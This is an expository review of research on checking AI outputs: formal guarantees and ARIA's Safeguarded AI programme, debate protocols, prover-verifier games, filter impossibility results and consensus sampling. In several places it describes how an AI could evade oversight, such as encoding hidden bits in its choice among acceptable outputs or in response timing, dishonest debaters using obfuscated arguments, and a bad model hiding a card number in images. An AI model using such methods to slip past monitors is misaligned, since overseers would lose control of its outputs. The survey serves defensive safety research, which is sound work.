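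An output can also meet the specification while carrying a hidden message. If 1,024 plans are all acceptable, the AI's choice among them can encode 10 bits, enough over many uses to pass instructions to another system or influence a person. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, proposes that the verifier require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. However, a reader pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information.

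### Mars landers and DNA

Critics of the framework mostly accept that proofs work for software. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that engineers used a formal tool to show that the software of the Perseverance rover's lander was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that the lander would land. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. Dickson expects proofs about AI to have the same limit, because they apply only to a description of the world.

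In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar point about the framework itself. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing programs, and likes formal methods, but argues that a proof that depends on a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. That effort might be better spent listing specific dangers and asking directly how each could arise.

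Dalrymple and colleagues had already given three replies to such doubts. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Every approach to safety assumes something about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them. And if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible.

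The first reply works only for uncertainty that the modellers know about. Modellers who don't know that exercise changes the effect of insulin won't widen the range to allow for it. The second reply is right, and written assumptions are a real advantage over ones hidden in training data, though writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. The third reply is weaker. A system may succeed by watching what happens and correcting course, as a driver does, without a model that predicts the whole journey. An AI can also do great damage with a plan that goes wrong. Even if it has an accurate model, that model may consist of billions of weights that nobody can audit.

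Much of the dispute has been about machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating years of its activity in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

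Ammann answers that a safe limit requires far less than a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect humans, one could show that no pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It shows well how a cautious model can avoid an impossible simulation, but it needs a sound bound on how each pair of proteins interacts, and Ammann accepts that the wider plan is beyond present capabilities. The test also leaves out harm that doesn't start with a virus entering a cell, such as harm from a sequence that someone inserts directly with gene-editing tools, which Dickson mentions.

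In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposes a simpler *gatekeeper* that compares each requested sequence with a list approved by a biosafety board and blocks everything else. The machine then needs no model of biology, because the board judges in advance which sequences are safe. Researchers who want a new sequence have to wait for the board to approve it. Omohundro denies ever having proposed that a machine should judge which DNA is safe, but the 2024 paper contains both ideas. One passage proposes machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and another describes an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the second idea but mostly doesn't apply to the first.

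Even a gatekeeper this simple has to run on a real machine, and Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine matches the one in the proof. A factory may have made a mistake or added a back door. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed *provably compliant systems* to address this problem. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory and processors that have proofs based on physics, then combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Each device would erase its cryptographic keys when it detected tampering, so an altered machine could no longer be authenticated as the original.

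There is good reason to extend safety guarantees to the hardware, because attacks on it can defeat software with a flawless proof. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Someone still has to inspect the factory before the first cryptographic key is installed in a chip. Ammann agrees that a cryptographic signature on a proof helps only if people can trust the hardware.

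### What the framework is for

Some of the disagreement disappears once the framework's authors say what they don't intend to prove. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a network with billions of weights is far too large for formal tools. Ammann largely agrees, and replies that the aim is to check a large model's outputs against a world model, not to verify its weights. Omohundro makes the same distinction, and adds that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep circuits within behaviour they understand. (An earlier section gave the same answer to arguments from undecidability.)

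Ammann also concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. It suits subjects with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. The concession about chatbots largely agrees with Dickson's point about misinformation. Whether a true photograph misleads depends on where somebody posts it and who sees it, and no modeller can know that in advance.

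Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates discuss closed, well-understood subjects when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it, and objected that runtime monitoring, which the framework recommends, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The last objection goes too far, since the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when observations no longer fit it. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that the areas where proofs work are not the ones where people most want them. Another reader asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover, and nobody in the discussion offered a figure.

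Ammann answers that narrow successes could still matter a great deal. Verified software for water supplies and power grids would make them harder for any AIs to attack, including unverified ones.

### Crisp rules outside, vague ones inside

*The Off-Support Barrier* (Watanabe, 2026) recommends enforcing exact, critical rules in the software around a model and leaving vague ones to training. For example, the software would block outgoing network connections, and training would teach the model to prefer legitimate solutions.

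The argument starts from the possibility that two sets of weights give identical answers on every kind of input in the training data but behave differently on other inputs, one safely and the other unsafely. Distinguishing them requires new kinds of input, not more repetitions of the same ones, and the inputs that matter change as the model changes.

Penalties can also be outweighed by rewards. If training subtracts 10 points whenever a model breaks a rule, but breaking the rule earns 12 extra points, training reinforces breaking it. A blocked network connection stops the model from connecting however many points it would earn, and doesn't rely on the model to follow a rule.

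Training is still useful. Models often carry good behaviour over to new situations, and Watanabe expects training to make bad behaviour rarer across the cases nobody can list. The outer rules also have weaknesses, since the software that enforces them may have bugs and people still have to work out which rules matter.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann summarises the original plan from early 2024. ARIA would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers that verify its outputs.

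The plan had three parts: tools for writing world models and proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use the tools, and applications. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA was already selecting teams, but Dalrymple thought it would more likely than not have chosen none of them.

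ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*. The first-phase projects continued, including one in which a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA said it made the change because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous models openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can get an equally capable model without one.

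Ammann, who took over as director, now judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The revised thesis focuses instead on *verified artefacts*, meaning software, chip designs and other products that AI agents create together with proofs. ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build and verify security-critical components and from teams that would attack them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

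These decisions are poor evidence that the original plan was technically impossible. ARIA stopped the machine learning work because other developers were making it unnecessary, and the doubts about gatekeepers are political. But the cancelled phase would have tested guarantees for AI in real physical systems, where the world model is hardest to get right. Such guarantees remain largely untested, and the revised thesis keeps them as a later goal.

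Software is a much easier place to start, because people wrote the rules of each programming language and can state them exactly. There is also a precedent from about a decade ago, when verified components in a US military research programme, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security experts. The components ran on real machines, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The main obstacle was the human labour that such proofs required.

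AI is quickly removing that obstacle. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that developers use their most powerful networks to write conventional programs with proofs, instead of deploying the networks directly. A person writes only the specification, and a checker of about 300 lines confirms the AI's proof. In tests, AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people had already written the program and the AI only had to supply the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are a year old, and AI has since produced far harder proofs in Lean.

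Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can replace learned systems at what they do best, such as recognising pedestrians. The risks from such tasks would remain.

Hatfield-Dodds also has a bet with one of the framework's authors about a much simpler physical object, a mechanical lock. The author wins if, by the end of 2026, someone designs a lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it and builds at least three copies. The author later put the chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started.

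## When the checker is a person or another model

Nobody can write an exact specification for a kind letter to a patient, a sound business plan or good legal advice. Most outputs of general models are like this, so a person or a second model has to judge them. The usual argument that this is enough goes as follows:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing one.
2. So an overseer can judge the answers of a more capable system.
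3. So the overseer can vet every output before anyone uses it.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike writes that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large code base that a model has written. If a second model points out a possible bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

Even if checking an output is always easier than producing it, an overseer may be unable to judge a much more capable system. A first-year mathematics student can often check a proof that took a second-year student a week to find. The same student may be unable to follow a professor's proof, even though the professor's colleagues can check it in an afternoon. Step 2 therefore holds only while checking is easier by enough to make up for the gap in ability. Step 3 also requires a judge who rarely errs and has enough time to check everything.

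### A puzzle, a program and a plan

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check. A filled grid is correct if it keeps the printed clues and each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Anyone can confirm this in a few minutes, no matter who solved the puzzle. Confirming by hand that the puzzle has only one solution is much harder, because it means ruling out every other way to fill the grid.

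Sudoku belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples like it make the claim that checking is easier than solving look more obvious than it is. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

Suppose a payroll program of 100,000 lines underpays anyone whose contract starts on 29 February. If someone reports this fault, an overseer can confirm it by entering one date, but confirming that the program has no faults requires searching all of it. If a program has 20 faults and a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the reviewer has only a 12% chance of catching them all. Leike's second model improves these odds, but when it reports no faults, it may have missed some. Wei notes that engineers need years to write the code for a site like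 Instagram, while checking that the site works is quick. The quick check covers only what a visitor can see, so it can miss a fault that leaks passwords.

The hardest case is a plan whose effects take years, such as a reform meant to keep a pension system solvent until 2070. An overseer can check the reform's arithmetic and legality, but whether it works depends on births, wages and future governments, and that evidence arrives long after the reform takes effect. Producing a good plan is also hard, so step 1 may be true even here. But the overseer has to distinguish good plans from plans that merely look good, which are easy to produce.

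An overseer can also reject any output they can't follow and ask for a simpler one. This works well for programs, since a programmer who needs a program that halts can accept only programs that obviously halt. It works less well for pension reforms, because their effects 40 years ahead are never obvious.

### Can people check the outputs that matter most?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that checking fails where the stakes are highest. His example in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to save the world from other dangerous AI systems. If people can't already perform such an act, an AI that can must know something they don't. Its plan relies on that knowledge, so the overseers can't foresee its results. If they could foresee everything the plan would do, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that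 field, and its plan wouldn't be powerful enough. He compares the overseers to people in the thirteenth century who can't tell from an air conditioner's design why the air comes out cold.

The AI proofs of 2026 show that people can rely on an output they couldn't have produced, which refutes a broad version of Yudkowsky's claim. They don't refute the version about actions in the world, because those proofs had exact statements and a sound checker, and whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on anything outside the computer.

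Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, arguing that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He also rejects the idea that safety needs a single pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research or convincing demonstrations of risk, and overseers could judge each one separately. He adds that his main hopes don't depend on being right about checking.

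John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is where he and Christiano differ most. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that if he researched his refrigerator, keyboard or carpet in depth, he would usually find it worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI. Even a formal proof that a refrigerator is the best one for him wouldn't help, since he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

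One reader answered that a buyer with an hour to spend wants a refrigerator that improves life, and can get one without finding every flaw, which seems right about shopping. The example shows that checking can be easier than producing and still not be good enough. It doesn't show that producing is easier, because a buyer who misses the flaws would still do far worse by building a refrigerator at home. Another reader suggested delegating mainly theoretical work that comes with proofs. *Can we safely automate alignment research* likewise argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

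Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a missed flaw in an AI's work would do. A missed flaw in a refrigerator, by comparison, wastes some electricity.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to misbehave in such a situation, the overseer can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

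Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the total value of the future, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of an error, and let T be the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to lose no more than about

ρk√T

compared with a system that always does what its overseers want. Suppose one decision can cost at most £1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Over a million decisions the loss is then about £100,000, or 10p each. Over 100 million decisions it falls to 1p each, because √T grows more slowly than T. If one decision could cost £10 billion, the same formula would permit losses larger than the world economy.

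Mathematicians have proved bounds like this only for problems simpler than training neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice. The argument also requires a good way to measure how well each decision went. Without one, he warns, things could get worse through thousands of steps that nobody understands, even if no single step matters much.

Checking a random sample of outputs works well when the stakes are low. Suppose a translation service handles a million requests a day, and reviewers read 1% of the results. If one translation in 200 is bad, they will see about 50 bad ones on the first day, enough to notice the problem and retrain the model. Customers will have received about 5,000 bad translations by then, but the service can apologise and redo them.

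Suppose instead that one output in the million is a command that deletes a hospital's records and their backups. The reviewers have a 1% chance of reading it, and if they read it after it has run, they can find out why the records are gone but can't recover them. To cut the chance of missing it to one in 1,000, they would have to check 99.9% of all commands before they run and judge every one correctly. When the stakes are this high, every output needs to be checked before it takes effect, by a reviewer who is much more reliable than most.

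### How reliable are the judges?

Models can be poor judges of their own work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, cites 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues in which language models acting as judges agreed well with people's preferences overall, but favoured some answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. It also cites 2024 work by Kamoi and colleagues, who found that models can't reliably correct their own answers without outside feedback. A judge that favours its own answers will tend to accept mistakes it would have made, so its errors are far from independent of those of the model it checks.

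Evidence on how well people check a model's outputs is mixed, and Zhang and colleagues review much of it. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. According to work from 2025, explanations optimised to sound plausible may mislead. But in an exploratory 2025 study of graduate admissions, people made better decisions and relied on the model more appropriately when they could deliberate with it.

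Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model challenges another's answers to very hard exam questions. The answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The challenger rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend. No people took part, so these results don't measure how well a person would do.

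### Debate

Debate is meant to help a weak judge by giving a second model a reason to expose the first one's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a large change to a code base. The reviewing model claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

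This works only if an honest debater can find the flaw. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater answers an easy question with a set of claims so hard to check that nobody can tell which is false. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which would mean factoring x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater has to challenge one claim at random and will probably pick a true one. Obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments that weren't designed to produce them.

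In the newer version, the *prover* breaks its claim into parts, and the *estimator* only has to state how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains an amount proportional to the error. If it is wrong, it loses that amount. In the example, the estimator can say that each of the ten claims is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. A prover that doesn't know which one is false can't expect to gain. If it picks a claim at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero.

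Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low in this way, using computation comparable to the prover's. But the bound on the estimator's work grows quickly with the number of parts in each claim. For q parts, it contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion when q is 10, so the number of parts has to stay very small.

To win, an honest prover must also be able to answer every question that the breakdown raises, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if making each part wrong with probability ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. (This ρ is unrelated to the one for low stakes.) If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most do is 4-stable, however many studies there are. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is only 100-stable, because a 1% doubt about each step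 can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem that three of the paper's current authors found and fixed.

The theorem also assumes that people judge the last, smallest question correctly, and it concerns average rewards over many questions. It supports debate as a way to train models to answer truthfully, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner's answer in any one debate is correct. Nobody has shown that ordinary training reaches the equilibrium between the two players that the theorem describes.

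Experiments with language models have been moderately encouraging. Hammond and Adam-Day summarise 2024 work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which judges did better when two models debated than when a single model argued for an answer. The gain over judging without help was fairly small, perhaps because nobody had trained the models to debate.

### Training the checker, and checking with people

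A *prover-verifier game* trains a prover and a verifier together. The verifier earns a reward for correct verdicts, and the prover's goals differ at least partly from the verifier's. Researchers hope that once neither can improve, the verifier will be a sound checker. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this can fail in the original game, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. They construct a problem that has a valid proof system, and prove that the two players can stop improving before they find one. They propose games with more rounds of questions, which can in principle handle many more problems.

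In a 2024 experiment with language models, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained provers and verifiers over several rounds. The helpful prover became more accurate, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure found the solutions easier to check. However, the experiment tested the verifier only against its own provers, while a fixed formal verifier, as in the Self-Proving models, comes with a proof that covers every prover.

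Zhang and colleagues look for a similar guarantee when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. Suppose that a correctly executed check lets a false claim pass with probability at most q, and that the person executes each check correctly with probability at least c. The real chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by one over this number, and any failure ends the review. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

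For example, there is a quick random test for whether one table of numbers is the product of two others, and a wrong product passes it at most half the time. With δ = 5%, a perfect checker needs five passes, and a checker who is right 90% of the time needs six. The checker's mistakes have a larger effect on true claims. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 50% chance of passing all six rounds with the 90% checker. If the checker is right 99% of the time, five rounds are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 90%.

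The main example is a conference schedule, where an organizer checks requirements at random, such as whether a speaker has two sessions at once. If only one requirement in a list of J fails, a random check finds it with probability 1/J, and a perfect checker needs about 3J checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. Checking the whole list would be quicker. Random checks work better when a false claim must fail many requirements. If at least a fifth of them would fail, a checker who is right 90% of the time needs 16 checks to reach the same 5% risk, however long the list is.

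The value of c is harder to justify than the mathematics. It has to hold for any text the model writes, including text chosen to confuse the reader. This is plausible when the checker compares two times in a schedule, but much less plausible when the checker judges whether a premise in an economic argument is reasonable.

### Harm that a filter can't recognise

Some harmful content may get past any practical filter, whether the filter checks prompts or outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* under cryptographic assumptions, mainly that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve.

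They show that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also show that for every model there is another model, and a definition of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This second result holds even for filters that use more computation than the model itself.

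Both theorems state that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they build are contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That goes further than the theorems, which rule out a method that works for every model and every kind of harm. The theorems don't affect a filter that compares a dose with 5 units, and Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The prompt theorem also assumes that the filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, so an overseer willing to refuse many of them can do better.

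### Consensus sampling

A system can limit unsafe outputs without recognising them. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this using the exact probability that a model gives to an output, which a person can't supply. If several models would have produced an output with similar probability, a single bad model can't be the only reason it appeared.

The method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it

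- picks one of the models at random and draws an output y from it,
- works out the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and
- releases y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If it has released nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, and they give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.0008, 0.0010 and 0.0012. The two smallest average 0.0009, which is 90% of the average of all three, so the method releases the answer 90% of the time it comes up. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer a probability of one half and each safe model gives it one in a billion, that answer comes up in about 17% of rounds, but the method releases it only about six times in a billion when it does. The chance of releasing it in any given round is therefore one in a billion, the same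 as if a safe model were used alone.

This works in general because the average of all k probabilities is also the chance that y comes up. It cancels, and the chance of releasing y in a given round is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the safe models. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and R rounds gives the guarantee:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

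The bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", and it doesn't assume that the models fail independently. It does require enough of them to be safe on the given prompt. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) suggested that today's models might have a 5% chance of giving in to a user who tries to get round their training. Multiplying that by ten gives a bound of 50%, which is too high to be useful. The method is better suited to harms that a safe model would almost never produce by chance, such as a secret message hidden in a picture.

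The drawback is that the method can abstain. If the two safe models overlap by at least 0.2 (the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities), it abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, where R is the number of rounds. This limit is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for 50, but with 50 rounds the risk can be up to 50 times a safe model's.

Two safe models may hardly overlap when they write long texts. Suppose both make the same 20 points in the same order. For each point, one picks at random between phrasings A and B, and the other between B and C. The only text both can produce uses B every time, so their overlap is about one in a million, although every version means the same. If the third model has no overlap with either of them, the method will nearly always abstain. It is more promising for yes-or-no decisions and short answers such as chemical formulas.

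Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures generated from 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary runs of the same image model, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in pictures that looked normal. Choosing a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none, but with only 30 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

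| Rounds | Abstentions in the test | Abstentions the theory predicts | Most that one picture can leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 1.6 bits |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 2 bits |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 2.3 bits |

Abstentions were so rare because the ordinary sources were all the same model and overlapped completely. Separately developed models would overlap much less. The last column follows from a theorem that one output reveals at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a bad model's secret, where R is the number of rounds. This limit applies to each output separately, so leaks can add up. With four rounds, leaking the 67-bit card number would take at least 29 pictures.

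*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that abstaining so often makes the method less useful, and proposes a version that always answers. If every round ends in rejection, this version releases one of the rejected outputs. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in its experiments, but its proof treats the risk from this last step as negligible, which is wrong when the models overlap little and there are few rounds. The rule for choosing among the rejected outputs also favours those to which a few models give very high probability. In the picture test, with two rounds, this version would release a picture with a hidden card number about 22% of the time.
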